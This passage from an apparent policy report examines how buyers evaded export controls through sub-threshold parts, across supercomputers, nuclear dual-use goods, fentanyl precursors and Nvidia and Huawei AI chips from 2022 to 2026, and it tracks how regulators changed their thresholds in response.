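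The government sometimes based an increase on machines it expected to come onto the market. It justified the 2002 limit by predicting that servers with 32 of Intel's Itanium processors would soon be widely available, and named ten companies. GAO contacted all ten and found that by May 2002 only Unisys was making one. Commerce received just 16 licence applications in 2001 for computers of 85,000 MTOPS or more, and approved 15. Defense officials told GAO that the government had set the new limit according to the market and what it thought it could control, rather than what the computers could do for a foreign military.

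In 2006 the government replaced the measure itself. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of New Formula for Calculating Computer Performance* (2006) explains that MTOPS counted short, low-precision operations that cheap chips performed easily, which overstated their value for scientific work by as much as a factor of two. The new measure, adjusted peak performance (APP), counts only high-precision arithmetic on numbers of 64 bits or more, and weights it by the type of processor:

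APP = 0.9 × *V* + 0.3 × *N*

Here *V* is the peak speed of the computer's vector processors, which apply one instruction to a whole row of numbers, and *N* is the peak speed of all its other processors, both in trillions of operations per second. A vector supercomputer reached the new limit of 0.75 at about 0.83 trillion operations per second, while a machine made of ordinary processors reached it at 2.5 trillion. The bureau chose the limit with Chinese clusters of ordinary computers in mind, several of which were already among the world's 500 fastest machines. In effect, it stopped trying to control machines that China could already assemble but kept control of the specialised ones that China could not.

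GAO's *President's Justification of the High Performance Computer Control Threshold* (2006) reports that the Commerce Department had licensed 29 computers for export since 2002 with extensive conditions attached, and that only one of them would have needed a licence under the new limit. GAO could not work out from the government's papers why the government had picked 0.75 as that limit. Several increases followed, including one in the Federal Register's *Wassenaar Arrangement 2015 Plenary Agreements Implementation* (2016). In March 2023 the limit rose from 29 to 70, more than 90 times the 2006 figure. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of 2021 Wassenaar Arrangement Decisions* (2023) explains that commercial servers were approaching the old limit and that the new one would leave room for a few years' growth.

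The control still had some effect in 1998. GAO's *Export Controls* testimony on its September 1998 findings held that third-tier countries could not freely get computers above 2,000 MTOPS from foreign suppliers. Goodman, Wolcott and Homer, in *High-Performance Computing, National Security Applications, and Export Control Policy* (1998), judged hardware controls still viable but much weaker than before. They set three conditions for an effective control: some important military problem must need the computers, a country of concern must be able to pursue that problem, and the computers must have features that make them controllable. Cases that strongly met all three were becoming hard to find. No one established what China or Russia gained as the limits rose. GAO asked the Defense Department for that assessment in 1998 and reported in 2006 that it was still missing.

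### Nuclear equipment

After India tested a nuclear device in 1974, the main exporting countries formed the Nuclear Suppliers Group. In 1978 they published a "trigger list" of equipment made especially for nuclear use, which members would export only under international safeguards. The list did not cover general industrial goods, such as machine tools and electrical equipment. The group then did not meet again until 1991.

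Pakistan had already begun to buy what the list left out. A. Q. Khan, a Pakistani metallurgist, had worked in the Netherlands for a subcontractor of Urenco, a European uranium enrichment company. He took home centrifuge designs and knowledge of the firms that supplied the parts. By 1976 Britain knew that Pakistan was buying uncontrolled goods, but coordinating controls with other suppliers took several years. When Britain restricted one kind of electrical equipment that Pakistan was ordering, Pakistani buyers sought its components instead, partly through Canada, to assemble the equipment at home.

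Iraq did the same on a larger scale in the 1980s. The Nuclear Suppliers Group's *Why were the NSG Part 2 Guidelines created?* describes a secret weapons programme, in a country it does not name, that relied heavily on acquiring unlisted dual-use items and building trigger-list equipment from them. Iraq also bought suppliers, and in 1987 an Iraqi front company took control of Matrix Churchill, a British machine-tool maker. The British government licensed some of the company's exports to Iraq, so a longer control list alone would not have stopped them.

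International inspectors uncovered much of the programme after the 1991 Gulf War. In April 1992 the suppliers met in Warsaw, where 27 countries agreed on a second list for dual-use goods and planned to apply it by the end of the year, a British minister told Parliament (Hansard, 1992). The list had 67 categories, according to NTI's *Nuclear Suppliers Group*.

A longer list still leaves some goods out, and several governments had begun to add catch-all controls to cover them. The United States announced one in December 1990, and the European Union adopted a common rule in 1994.

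Khan's network, which by then was selling centrifuge technology to other countries, got around these too by ordering parts from companies in countries with few export controls. In October 2003 American and British intelligence had a ship bound for Libya diverted to Italy, where inspectors found centrifuge components from a factory in Malaysia. The company that made them said it had believed they were for the oil and gas industry. Malaysia had no general law on strategic exports until 2010.

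In April 2004 the UN Security Council required every country to control exports related to weapons of mass destruction. That year the members of the Nuclear Suppliers Group also agreed that each member's law should include a nuclear catch-all, according to the group's *The History of the NSG*. The group encourages members to tell one another when they refuse an export under the catch-all.

There is little public evidence on how well catch-all controls work. A German case from 2003 is one of the better-known successes. An exporter applied to send aluminium tubes to a Chinese aircraft company. Officials suspected that the real customer was North Korea and told him he needed a licence. He shipped 22 tonnes anyway. German authorities had the cargo stopped in Egypt, and a court later convicted him. The control gave officials legal grounds to act, but they could use it only because they already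 suspected that the stated buyer was not the real one.

An exporter without such a warning may know very little, since a front company will supply a plausible story. Some governments have therefore lowered the level of knowledge that triggers a licence requirement. EU law requires a licence if the authorities inform the exporter of a forbidden use or the exporter is aware of one. Belgium's Flemish and Walloon regions also require one if the exporter has grounds for suspicion (Official Journal of the European Union, 2026). The lower standard covers more sales, but it also gives careful exporters more reason to refuse lawful ones.

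EU governments denied 487 dual-use transactions in 2024 and authorised exports worth €77.6 billion, according to the European Commission's *Report highlights EU's continued efforts* (2026). The denials cover all dual-use controls, so the total does not show how many involved unlisted goods, and it cannot include buyers who never applied for a licence. In *International nuclear trade controls*, Stewart argues that the reforms after Iraq were real improvements but too limited to deal with the wider risks of nuclear-related trade.

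### Drug precursors

Fentanyl is a synthetic opioid made from particular chemicals called precursors. A 1988 UN convention lists precursors for many drugs and requires governments that have joined it to monitor trade in these chemicals and act against their diversion. Exporting countries can use an online system to warn importing countries before a shipment leaves. The International Narcotics Control Board (INCB), an independent UN-backed body, oversees the system.

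In March 2017, at the request of the United States, the UN Commission on Narcotic Drugs placed the two immediate precursors of fentanyl, NPP and ANPP, under international control. The listing took effect that October, and China, the main source, applied it from February 2018. In May 2019 China also banned fentanyl-type drugs as a class. Direct shipments of finished fentanyl from China to American buyers fell sharply, and Mexican trafficking groups, which bought chemicals from China, became the main producers for the US market.

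The chemicals they bought changed as well. Sellers began to offer unlisted substitutes from an earlier stage of production, and others that a buyer could easily convert into a listed chemical. These substitutes are the chemical equivalent of unfinished parts. The INCB received reports of them through a system that customs and police forces use to alert one another to suspicious shipments. The US Drug Enforcement Administration (DEA), which analyses seized fentanyl for traces of how it was made, also found that producers had changed their methods.

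The commission listed three of the substitutes in March 2022 and two more in March 2024. China applied controls to the first group in September 2024 and the second in July 2025, so sellers there had more than a year after each UN decision before the controls applied to them. The INCB keeps a separate watch list of unlisted chemicals and asks governments and companies to look out for them, but compliance is voluntary. In 2024 the commission also tried listing whole families of related chemicals, including some that traffickers had not yet used, for amphetamine-type drugs but not for fentanyl. American law has something close to a catch-all, which makes it a crime to supply any chemical while knowing, or having reasonable cause to believe, that the buyer will use it to make an illegal drug.

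US border officers seized about 2,800 pounds of fentanyl in fiscal year 2019, about 27,000 pounds in 2023 and about 21,900 pounds in 2024. American deaths involving synthetic opioids, mostly fentanyl, rose from about 28,000 in 2017 to about 74,000 in 2022, then fell to about 48,000 in 2024. The 2017 listing clearly did not stop production. It is harder to tell whether it raised costs or delayed growth, because seizures also depend on how hard officers search. Precursor seizures are a worse guide, since officers often have no legal reason to hold an unlisted chemical, and a new listing can raise the count even if trade stays the same.

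Overdose deaths later fell, so precursor controls may not have failed entirely. In 2025 the DEA reported that fentanyl powder had become less pure and that some Mexican producers were struggling to obtain key chemicals. Wider use of naloxone, which reverses overdoses, and better access to treatment probably also reduced deaths. If precursor controls contributed, they did so only after several rounds of adding chemicals to the control lists and more Chinese enforcement.

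### The customs rule on unfinished articles

Customs officers have dealt with unfinished goods for much longer, because a product and its parts often carry different tariffs. More than 200 countries and territories classify goods under the World Customs Organization's Harmonized System. Under the system's General Rule of Interpretation 2(a), an incomplete or unfinished article is classified as the finished one if, as presented to customs, it already has the finished article's "essential character". A complete article that arrives unassembled is classified as if it were assembled.

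The organisation's notes extend this to a blank, which is a piece that has the approximate shape of the finished article and, other than in exceptional cases, can only be used to make it. Bars, tubes and other material without that shape do not qualify. ATF similarly excludes raw castings, but it also estimates how much work remains, while the customs officer considers what the object already is.

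The phrase "as presented" matters most for evasion, as a dispute over Chinese car tariffs showed. China charged 25% on imported cars and about 10% on most parts. In the mid-2000s, it adopted what was in effect an aggregation rule to stop manufacturers from importing cars in pieces at the lower rate. The rule applied the 25% rate to parts that together had the essential character of a car, even if they came in separate shipments from different suppliers. The European Union, the United States and Canada complained, and in 2008 the World Trade Organization ruled against China. Its judges treated the charge as an internal tax on foreign parts because it depended on what the manufacturer assembled after the parts entered the country.

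The customs rule does not carry over to export controls, because each control list has its own definitions. A government could add an essential-character test to a control list, and customs services have decades of rulings on how to apply one. But an exporter who gets a licence requirement wrong may face prison, rather than the payment an importer usually owes for a wrong tariff classification, and courts tend to demand a clearer rule before they allow imprisonment.

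### What case histories can and cannot prove

These histories are good evidence that buyers can evade controls through parts below the threshold. They show that linking uncontrolled computers is a practical problem and that buyers will order the components of something they cannot order whole. The dates are also well established, and in each history the regulator repeatedly moved the threshold after buyers or the market had passed it.

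These case histories cannot show how often controls fail. People study supercomputers, Iraq and fentanyl because something went wrong, and the failures led to audits, inspections and prosecutions. A control that works leaves few records. If a weapons programme drops a plan because it cannot buy one machine, the decision may appear only in its own files. A fairer test would start from a complete list, such as the 67 categories of 1992, and trace what happened to every item on it.

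Even a well-documented case can't show what would have happened without the controls. Pakistan built a bomb despite them, but no one knows how much sooner it would have done so otherwise, and a delay of several years can matter a great deal to the government that imposed it. The evidence can also come late. From 1949 to 1994, a committee called CoCom ran the Western embargo on technology for the Soviet bloc. McLoughlin and Fergusson write that the embargo's impact became clear only after the bloc collapsed and outsiders could see how poor its technology was. Central planning had also held that technology back, and nobody has separated the two causes.

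## AI chips designed to fall just under the export limit: the record of rules and products

Since October 2022 the US government has limited AI chip exports to China through three published rules and one private letter. Nvidia, which makes most of the world's AI chips, responded to the first two rules and the letter with new products just inside the limits. The dates and Nvidia's chip specifications are public, so anyone can work out how close each product came to the limits.

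### The 2022 limits, the A800 and the H800

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) set the first limits in *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2022), which required a licence to send certain chips to China. Most applications faced a presumption of denial. A chip needed a licence only if it reached two limits at once. The first was a performance score of 4,800, on a measure that BIS later renamed TPP with little change. The second was the speed of the interconnect, the links over which a chip exchanges data with other chips. ArentFox's *Summary of ECCN Changes* (2022) gives this limit as 600 gigabytes per second, summed over all the chip's inputs and outputs except those to memory. Weaker chips went into a lower category, under what Wilson Sonsini's *BIS Implements New Semiconductor and Supercomputer related Export Controls* calls anti-terrorism controls, which restrict sales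 to countries such as Iran and North Korea but not to China.

Both limits closely matched Nvidia's A100, which came out in 2020 and was then the standard chip for training AI models. It performs 624 trillion operations a second on 8-bit numbers, so its score is 624 × 8 = 4,992, about 4% over the limit. Its links to other chips run at exactly 600 gigabytes per second. The newer H100 was far above both limits.

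A chip needed a licence only if it met both tests, so a designer could avoid the licence by staying under either one. Nvidia did so by slowing the interconnect. In November 2022, a month after the rule, it announced the A800, which had the A100's arithmetic and memory but links of only 400 gigabytes per second. The H800 followed in March 2023, also with links of 400 gigabytes per second, down from the H100's 900. It kept the H100's score of 15,832, more than three times the performance limit. Nvidia also removed most of the H800's 64-bit arithmetic, which matters for scientific simulation but hardly at all for AI.

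Chips that train a model together must constantly exchange partial results, and slow links leave them waiting. But Nvidia had slowed only the links between chips in the same server, which usually holds eight. Traffic between servers runs over a separate network, which was already slower and did not change.

The Chinese company DeepSeek trained its V3 model on 2,048 H800s. Its engineers reported in December 2024 that they used 20 of each chip's 132 processing units, about 15%, to move data, and wrote software that let the chip communicate and calculate at the same time. A team using H100s would also have needed some of those units to move data. The performance that the H800's buyers lost, *L* in the earlier inequality, was therefore small, at least for a team with very good engineers.

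### The October 2023 limits

A year after the first rule, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) replaced these tests in *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023). The law firm Baker McKenzie notes that BIS dropped the interconnect test and added one for performance density. According to Export Compliance Daily's *New China Chip Controls Designed to Target Loopholes, Will Be Continually Updated*, BIS wanted to stop companies from "simply purchasing a larger number of smaller datacenter AI chips" that together would match a restricted one.

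As formulas, TPP and performance density are:

TPP = 2 × *M* × *b*

Performance density = TPP ÷ *A*

Here *M* is how many trillion multiply-and-add steps the chip can perform each second, and *b* is the bit length of the numbers. The formula doubles *M* because each step counts as two operations. Advertised speeds usually include this doubling, so multiplying them by the bit length gives TPP. A chip that handles several bit lengths gets the highest of its scores. Datasheets often also list a "sparse" speed, which assumes that half the numbers in a calculation are zero, but TPP uses the lower "dense" speed, according to CSET. *A* is the area, in square millimetres, of the logic dies made with modern transistor designs (roughly the 16-nanometre generation and later), excluding separate memory stacks.

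For chips designed or marketed for data centres, the rule set these limits:

| Requirement | TPP | Performance density |
|---|---|---|
| Full licence | 4,800 or more | Any |
| Full licence | 1,600 or more | 5.92 or more |
| Notification | 2,400 up to 4,800 | 1.6 up to 5.92 |
| Notification | 1,600 or more | 3.2 up to 5.92 |

The two lower rows covered what officials called "gray-zone" chips, which a well-funded buyer could still use to train large models. For China and other countries under a US arms embargo, the exporter had to notify BIS 25 days before shipping. Latham & Watkins' *US Department of Commerce Continues to Expand Export Controls Related to Semiconductors* (2023) notes that the exporter also had to wait for BIS to confirm the sale, so the notification was in practice a quicker kind of licence.

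The density threshold makes it harder to avoid the licence requirement by splitting a chip into smaller ones. If an H100 were cut into quarters, each quarter would have a TPP of 3,958, below 4,800, and four of them would do the arithmetic of one H100. But cutting a chip reduces its area and performance by the same factor, so each quarter would keep the H100's density of 19.45 and still need a full licence. The pieces would avoid that requirement only at about a tenth of an H100, where the TPP falls below 1,600, and a buyer would then have to connect ten of them to replace one chip.

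Under the density limits, a designer who wanted to sell a data-centre chip with a TPP just under 4,800 without notification would need about 3,000 square millimetres of silicon to keep its density below 1.6. The largest die that a current lithography machine can print in one exposure is about 860 square millimetres.

BIS kept the circuit-board count described earlier. That count also adds together chiplets, the small dies that a manufacturer joins in one package, but it counts two boards in the same server separately.

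### How narrowly the H20 escaped

By early November 2023, about three weeks after BIS announced the rule, the trade press was describing three new Nvidia chips for China, the H20, L20 and L2. The table compares them with earlier chips, using figures calculated from Nvidia's published speeds and die sizes.

| Chip | TPP | Logic area (mm²) | Density | Links to other chips (GB/s) | Memory bandwidth (GB/s) |
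|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A100 (80 GB) | 4,992 | 826 | 6.04 | 600 | 2,039 |
| A800 (80 GB) | 4,992 | 826 | 6.04 | 400 | 2,039 |
| H100 | 15,832 | 814 | 19.45 | 900 | 3,350 |
| H800 | 15,832 | 814 | 19.45 | 400 | 3,350 |
| H20 | 2,368 | 814 | 2.91 | 900 | 4,000 |
| L20 | 1,912 | 609 | 3.14 | 64 | 864 |
| L2 | 1,544 | 295 | 5.24 | 64 | 300 |

The H20 performs 296 trillion 8-bit operations a second, so its total processing performance is 296 × 8 = 2,368. That is 32 points below 2,400, where the first notification row begins. If Nvidia had run the chip 1.4% faster, it would have had to notify BIS of each sale. The H20 is above the second notification row's minimum of 1,600, but its performance density of 2.91 is 9% below the 3.2 at which that row would have applied.

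The other two chips fell just under different limits. The L20's density was 2% below the limit of 3.2, and the L2's TPP was 3.5% below the limit of 1,600. Three chips this close to three separate limits can't be a coincidence, and Nvidia said it was designing products to comply with the rules.

The H20 has a low density because it uses the same large die as the H100 with much of the arithmetic circuitry switched off, and the rule counts the die's whole area, including the disabled circuits. A buyer needed 6.7 H20s to match one H100's peak arithmetic. Reuters reported in early 2024 that Chinese distributors were asking $12,000 to $15,000 for an H20. At those prices, matching one H100 would have cost at least $80,000, while an H100 sold for roughly $25,000 to $30,000 elsewhere. For training, the H20's disadvantage against the H100 was much larger than the H800's.

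### What the H20 kept

With the interconnect test gone, Nvidia could give the H20 the H100's full interconnect speed of 900 gigabytes per second. The rules had never limited memory bandwidth, the rate at which a processor can read its own memory, and the H20's was 4,000 gigabytes per second, 19% more than the H100's 3,350. The H20 also had more memory, with 96 gigabytes to the H100's 80.

Memory bandwidth matters most when a company runs a finished model to answer users, which is called inference. A language model writes its answer in tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and the chip must read the model's weights from memory for each new token. A model with 70 billion weights stored as 8-bit numbers takes up 70 gigabytes. An H20 can read all of those weights 57 times a second, and an H100 can read them 48 times. With a single user, the H20 therefore generates tokens faster and *L*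 is negative, even though the H20 has only 15% of the H100's arithmetic performance.

The H20 loses this lead when a company serves many users at once. One reading of the weights can produce a token for every user, but each token also takes about 140 billion operations. In this simplified example, which leaves out the memory each conversation needs, arithmetic speed begins to limit the H20 at about 37 users, and the H100 overtakes it at about 44. With 300 users, the H100 is more than six times as fast. Arithmetic speed also limits how fast a chip reads a long prompt, because it can process all the prompt's tokens together. The H20 was therefore excellent for some kinds of inference and poor for others, and a company with both chips could divide the work between them.

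BIS wrote the 2023 rule mainly with training in mind. OpenAI's o1, in September 2024, and DeepSeek's R1, in January 2025, then popularized "reasoning" models, which write out thousands of tokens of working before they answer, so each question needs much more inference. Developers also train these models partly by having them attempt problems repeatedly, which is largely text generation. Chinese technology companies increased their H20 orders after R1 came out. BIS had measured the quantity that mattered most in 2023, but within about 18 months one it left out had become comparably important.

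### Gaming chips

Chips not meant for data centres are exempt if their TPP is below 4,800, whatever their density. A gaming chip for China with a TPP of 4,800 or more needs the 25-day notification. CSET writes that BIS and compliance lawyers look at whether a chip has data-centre features, such as a high-bandwidth connection socket, and at how the company advertises it.

Nvidia's best gaming card in 2023, the RTX 4090, had a TPP of about 5,285. In December 2023 Nvidia released the RTX 4090 D for China, at about 4,708. Nvidia did the same with the next generation in January 2025. The standard RTX 5090 had a TPP of about 6,704, and the RTX 5090 D for China had 4,750, 1% below the limit.

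The RTX 4090 D and the L20 share a die design. The L20, sold for data centres, had to be cut to a TPP of 1,912, while the RTX 4090 D, sold for games, could keep nearly two and a half times as much. The legal difference depends on how the seller designs and advertises the product, but buyers are free to use it for something else.

From late 2023, technology news sites reported that workshops in China were moving the processors from RTX 4090 cards onto new boards, with slimmer coolers that let several cards fit in one server. Later reports described cards with 48 gigabytes of memory, twice the original amount. These reports rest mostly on photographs, sales listings and cards that reviewers bought, which prove that the trade exists but not how large it is. The converted cards lack Nvidia's fast links between chips, so they suit small models far better than large training runs.

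### The letter of April 2025 and its reversal

On 9 April 2025 the US government told Nvidia by letter that it would need a licence to send H20s to China. The requirement also covered any other chip that matched the H20's memory bandwidth, its interconnect bandwidth or a combination of the two. BIS had dropped interconnect bandwidth from its rules 18 months earlier and had never limited memory bandwidth. AMD also needed a licence for its comparable MI308. Nvidia had sold $4.6 billion of H20s that quarter before the requirement took effect, and it wrote off $4.5 billion in inventory and purchase commitments.

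A letter to one company takes effect at once and needs no public comment, but outsiders can't easily read the limits it sets. Reuters later put the limit on memory bandwidth at 1,400 gigabytes per second, and Nvidia was soon selling two products below it. In August 2025 Nvidia replaced the RTX 5090 D with a version that had a memory bandwidth of 1,344 gigabytes per second instead of 1,792. Its RTX Pro 6000D, a workstation and server card for China, had 1,398.

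The H20 requirement was strict for only about three months. In July 2025 Nvidia announced that the US government had promised to grant licences, and in August it agreed to give the government 15% of its revenue from the sales. By then the Chinese government had summoned Nvidia over alleged security risks in the chip and was discouraging companies from buying it. Nvidia sold only about $50 million of H20s in the quarter that ended in October 2025. In September, Chinese regulators reportedly told large companies to stop buying the RTX Pro 6000D too.

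### The January 2026 rule

In December 2025 President Trump announced that Nvidia could sell the H200 to approved Chinese customers. The H200 has the same processor as the H100, so its TPP is also 15,832, but it has more memory and a higher memory bandwidth of 4,800 gigabytes per second. Its TPP is 6.7 times that of the H20, whose sale to China the government had stopped eight months earlier.

The rule that followed, published in the Federal Register (2026), replaced a presumption of refusal with case-by-case review for chips with a TPP under 21,000 and memory bandwidth under 6,500 gigabytes per second. These limits again correspond to particular products. AMD's MI325X, which the rule names as an example alongside the H200, has a TPP of about 20,919, 0.4% below the limit. Nvidia's newer B200 exceeds both limits, with a TPP of about 36,000 and memory bandwidth of about 8,000 gigabytes per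 second, so BIS would still normally refuse to license its export.

Two of the conditions make it pointless to design a special chip for these limits. The chip must already have been on sale in the United States when BIS published the rule, and the total TPP of a product shipped to China may be no more than half the total shipped to American customers. A chip made only for China would therefore have a quota of zero. The applicant must also explain any change to the product's specifications since its launch. These are sensible additions after three years of products designed to the limit, though BIS made them while permitting a chip much more powerful than any of those products.

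The seller must also certify that the exports will not delay American orders and list any customers in China or seven other places, including Russia and Iran, who will use the chips remotely. *US approved AI chip sales for China firms, including Tencent, Alibaba*, by Eastland and Ford, lists a 25% share of revenue for the US government as another condition. The published rule does not mention this payment, which the government collects through a tariff on chips that pass through the United States on their way to China.

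### Approvals and deliveries

BIS predicted about 100 extra licence applications a year. In November 2026, the House Foreign Affairs Committee's *Chairman Brian Mast Exercises Legislative Authority to Publicly Release AI Chip License* (2026) disclosed that, from December 2025 to May 2026, sellers asked to export 3.4 million chips to China and BIS approved more than 879,000, or about 26%.

Alibaba was approved for 75,000 of the roughly 950,000 chips it requested, Tencent for all 150,000 it requested, Baidu for 43,000, and the carmaker BYD for 4,000. The Pentagon now lists all four among companies it accuses of aiding China's military, but Eastland and Ford note that only Tencent was formally on the list when BIS approved the sales. Defending its decisions to Goel in *Trump admin cleared over 879k AI chip sales to Chinese firms*, the Commerce Department pointed to the security conditions in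 the January rule. Goel identifies the chips as H200s and MI325Xs, but Eastland and Ford write that the document did not specify which chips these companies had applied for.

If all the approved chips were H200s, together they could do as much arithmetic as about 5.9 million H20s. Analysts estimated that Nvidia shipped roughly one million H20s in 2024. On paper, six months of licences allowed several times as much computing power as a year of sales of the H20, which fell below the 2023 limits.

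Far fewer chips arrived than the US had approved. *Nvidia and AMD cleared for massive AI chip exports to China* (Mathur, 2026) reports that the disclosure marks several of the largest approved orders "not shipped". According to Outlook India's *US Approved 879,000 AI Chips To China*, no H200s had reached China by May 2026, and in July a Commerce official told the committee that shipments had begun but were very few. China was also deciding case by case which imports to allow. *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses* (James, 2026) reports that ByteDance and Tencent received deliveries in August, but that each had to keep most of its allowance outside the mainland.

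Nvidia earned $2.4 billion from H200 sales to China in the three months to October 2026, about 2.2% of its data-centre revenue. At an assumed price of $25,000 to $35,000 per chip, that would be 70,000 to 95,000 chips, or about a tenth of the number approved. Nvidia told investors in November that it had stopped all H200 shipments to China, including those with a licence. Chinese policy and Nvidia's own decisions therefore did more than the American limit to determine how many chips reached China.

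### How long each correction took

| US action | Product | Time until the product appeared | Time until the next US restriction |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2022 rule | A800 | 1 month | 11 months |
| October 2022 rule | H800 | 5 months | 7 months |
| October 2023 rule | H20 | 3 weeks | 17 months |

The first and last product times are somewhat misleading. The government had told Nvidia in August 2022 to stop selling A100s and H100s to China without a licence, so Nvidia had more than two months to prepare the A800. For the H20, three weeks is the time until the first press reports, and large deliveries began only in 2024. Even so, Nvidia took weeks or months to modify an existing chip, and the government always took longer to issue its next restriction.

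When companies asked for more time to adjust to new rules, BIS replied that a six-month delay in 2022 would have let Chinese buyers stockpile chipmaking equipment and supercomputer parts. The same reasoning applies to the 11 months when the A800 was on sale. In August 2023 the Financial Times reported that Chinese internet companies had ordered $5 billion of Nvidia chips, including about 100,000 A800s for delivery that year. Once the October 2023 rule was out, BIS told Nvidia to stop shipping its most powerful chips about three weeks before the rule was due to take effect.

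Gina Raimondo, then the commerce secretary, promised in October 2023 to update the rules at least once a year. That December she warned that if a company redesigned a chip around a limit to help China with AI, she would control that chip the next day. The H20 was already public knowledge, but the government did not restrict it until 16 months later, under another administration. BIS may have decided that the H20 was acceptable because it complied with limits the agency had just chosen, in which case the delay was partly a policy choice.

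Congress has considered taking over some of these decisions through the AI Overwatch Act, a bill that would write performance limits into law (Tom's Hardware, *Congress wants veto power over Trump administration for AI chip exports*). That would make it harder for an administration to loosen the limits, but correcting them after the next chip redesign would also take longer.

### Two readings of the record

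Critics of the limits can point out that Chinese companies bought close equivalents of the best American chips for most of a year, and that DeepSeek trained a leading model on them. Those companies could then buy the H20, which was better than the H100 for some inference. Nvidia could design a new chip to fit each new limit. Some critics think the policy was mistaken from the start. Robert Atkinson of the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a Washington think tank, argued in 2023 that American companies would lose sales that pay for their research, while China would have more reason to develop its own chips. By August 2026, according to James, Chinese chips dominated the Chinese market. The Chinese government was also steering buyers away from Nvidia by then, so the American limits were not the only cause.

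The other reading is that every redesign reduced performance, and that the reductions grew. The A800 had two-thirds of the A100's interconnect speed. The H20 had less than half the arithmetic performance of the A100, a chip from 2020, at a time when American companies were buying H100s and then B200s. A Chinese company that wanted to train a very large model on H20s had to buy, house and power several times as many chips as an American competitor.

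The second reading fits the 2023 limits better than the 2022 ones. The 2022 interconnect limit did little because good engineers could largely work around slower interconnects. The 2023 limits on TPP and density did reduce the arithmetic available for training, and their main failure was leaving memory bandwidth unrestricted. In both cases, BIS's choice of which quantity to measure mattered most. Setting the 2022 interconnect limit at 500 gigabytes per second instead of 600 would not have stopped the A800.

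Specifications list peak speeds, but real programs reach only a fraction of them, and that fraction varies by chip and task. Neither Nvidia nor its customers publish how many chips of each type were used for training and how many for inference. Chinese developers also used smuggled chips, chips rented abroad and chips bought before the rules took effect, so the quality of their models is weak evidence about any one product. DeepSeek's success with the H800 may owe more to its engineers than to the chip, and no one knows what the same team would have built with as many H100s as it wanted.

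## Unfinished dies and removable memory: case reports

The A800 and the H20 were finished chips with published specifications. Huawei, the Chinese company whose Ascend chips are Nvidia's main rival in China, depended on foreign parts. Its best AI chip in 2025, the Ascend 910C, contains two processor dies and eight stacks of high-bandwidth memory (HBM). Most of the dies came from TSMC in Taiwan and most of the memory from Samsung in South Korea, although US rules were meant to stop Huawei from getting either. Of the reported cases, these are closest to the unfinished gun receiver, though the memory resembles it more than the dies do.

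### The December 2024 memory rule

China could not easily replace foreign HBM. Wang notes in *Export Controls and HBM* that CXMT, the leading Chinese memory maker, had only recently begun mass-producing HBM2, which Samsung had made since 2016. On 2 December 2024 the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Foreign-Produced Direct Product Rule Additions, and Refinements to Controls for Advanced Computing* added HBM to the control list. The rule covers any stack that moves more than 2 gigabytes per second per square millimetre of its area. A stack of Samsung's HBM2E, an older type that Huawei used heavily, moves about 410 gigabytes per second and measures roughly 110 square millimetres, which puts it above the threshold at about 3.7. The United States can apply the rule to South Korean memory because it claims jurisdiction over certain foreign goods made with American technology.

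The exemption for memory packaged with a processor was meant for permitted chips such as the H20, which came with HBM already attached and would otherwise have needed a licence for their memory alone. But it also let a seller avoid the licence by shipping the same memory packaged with a weak processor.

### A month to stockpile

Exporters did not have to comply with the HBM controls until 31 December. *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp*, a SemiAnalysis report (Patel, Kourabi and colleagues, 2025), estimates that Samsung sent China 7 million HBM stacks that month and 11.4 million in all. Other suppliers and routes bring the report's total to 13 million, enough for about 1.6 million Ascend 910Cs. AI Frontiers gives the same 7 million for December and another 6 million for the preceding months. It relies on SemiAnalysis elsewhere, so the matching totals are probably not independent.

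Sales figures from 2024 also point to stockpiling. According to Wang, China provided about 20% of Samsung's HBM revenue that year, while Chinese-designed AI chips used only about 1% of the world's HBM. Samsung was one of the two dominant producers, so Chinese companies were probably buying far more memory than they were putting into chips. Samsung had reason to sell, because it was struggling to qualify its newest HBM for Nvidia's products. Press reports had also given buyers months of warning that controls were coming. BIS had cited stockpiling as a reason not to delay its earlier rules, and this time a delay of only four weeks was enough to allow it.

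Most of these sales were probably legal. Until the deadline, Samsung could sell HBM to most Chinese companies without a licence, but since 2020 foreign suppliers have needed one to sell goods made with American technology to Huawei. Patel and colleagues write that Samsung sold the memory to Chinese customers, who passed it on to Huawei. If so, whether Samsung broke the rules depends on what it knew about its customers. US authorities do not appear to have accused it of anything.

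### Memory shipped on cheap processors

In *Huawei AI CloudMatrix 384* (April 2025), Patel, Nishball and Xie named the companies they believed were behind the removable memory described earlier. In their account, Samsung's HBM2E went to CoAsia Electronics, its sole HBM distributor in Greater China, and CoAsia shipped it to Faraday Technology, a Taiwanese company that designs chips for other firms. Faraday had a packaging company, SPIL, mount the memory beside a cheap logic die, then sent the packages to China. The authors believed the memory was weakly bonded on purpose.

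In the memory trade, the seller did extra work, unlike the seller of a gun kit, who leaves work undone. The seller packaged the memory with a throwaway processor so that the product would count as something else, and the buyer then removed the memory. The finishing cost, *F* in the earlier inequality, therefore included the processor, its packaging and any memory damaged during removal.

Faraday denied the story the next day. In *網傳間接出貨HBM給華為 智原：不實謠言*, a report for Taiwan's Central News Agency, 張 (2025) quotes the company as saying that it has no direct or indirect business with Huawei and that the claim it helped customers remove HBM for Huawei is a false rumour. 高 reports in *智原遭外媒曝華為繞過制裁取得HBM 公司急重訊澄清* that Faraday made the denial in a formal notice to investors. The notice does not address whether Faraday sold packages of memory and minimal processors to other Chinese customers. Samsung,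 CoAsia and SPIL do not appear to have replied publicly.

Faraday's accounts support part of the story. Its revenue reached a record NT$7.4 billion in the first quarter of 2025, and 張 attributes this to HBM that Faraday bought for its packaging customers. So Faraday was handling a lot of HBM just after the controls took effect. The accounts do not show what the customers did with it.

They also put a rough upper limit on the trade. Faraday's revenue for the quarter was about $226 million. AI Frontiers values the 7 million stacks from the final month at more than $1 billion, or at least $143 each. If Faraday had earned all its revenue by reselling memory at that price, it would have sold about 1.6 million stacks, an eighth of the 13 million that China acquired in total. The real number must be lower, because Faraday also had its ordinary design business. On these figures, China got several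 times as much memory during the month-long delay as it did from the removable packages in the following quarter.

Patel and colleagues described the shipments as technically allowed, but that is debatable. The exemption requires the package's main function to be processing, and in September 2025 the firm called these chips non-functional. If the processor did no useful work, BIS could argue that the package was only a container for memory and had needed a licence. A customs officer looking for the "essential character" of the package might well agree. BIS does not appear to have published a decision on the question.

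### Whether the trade stopped

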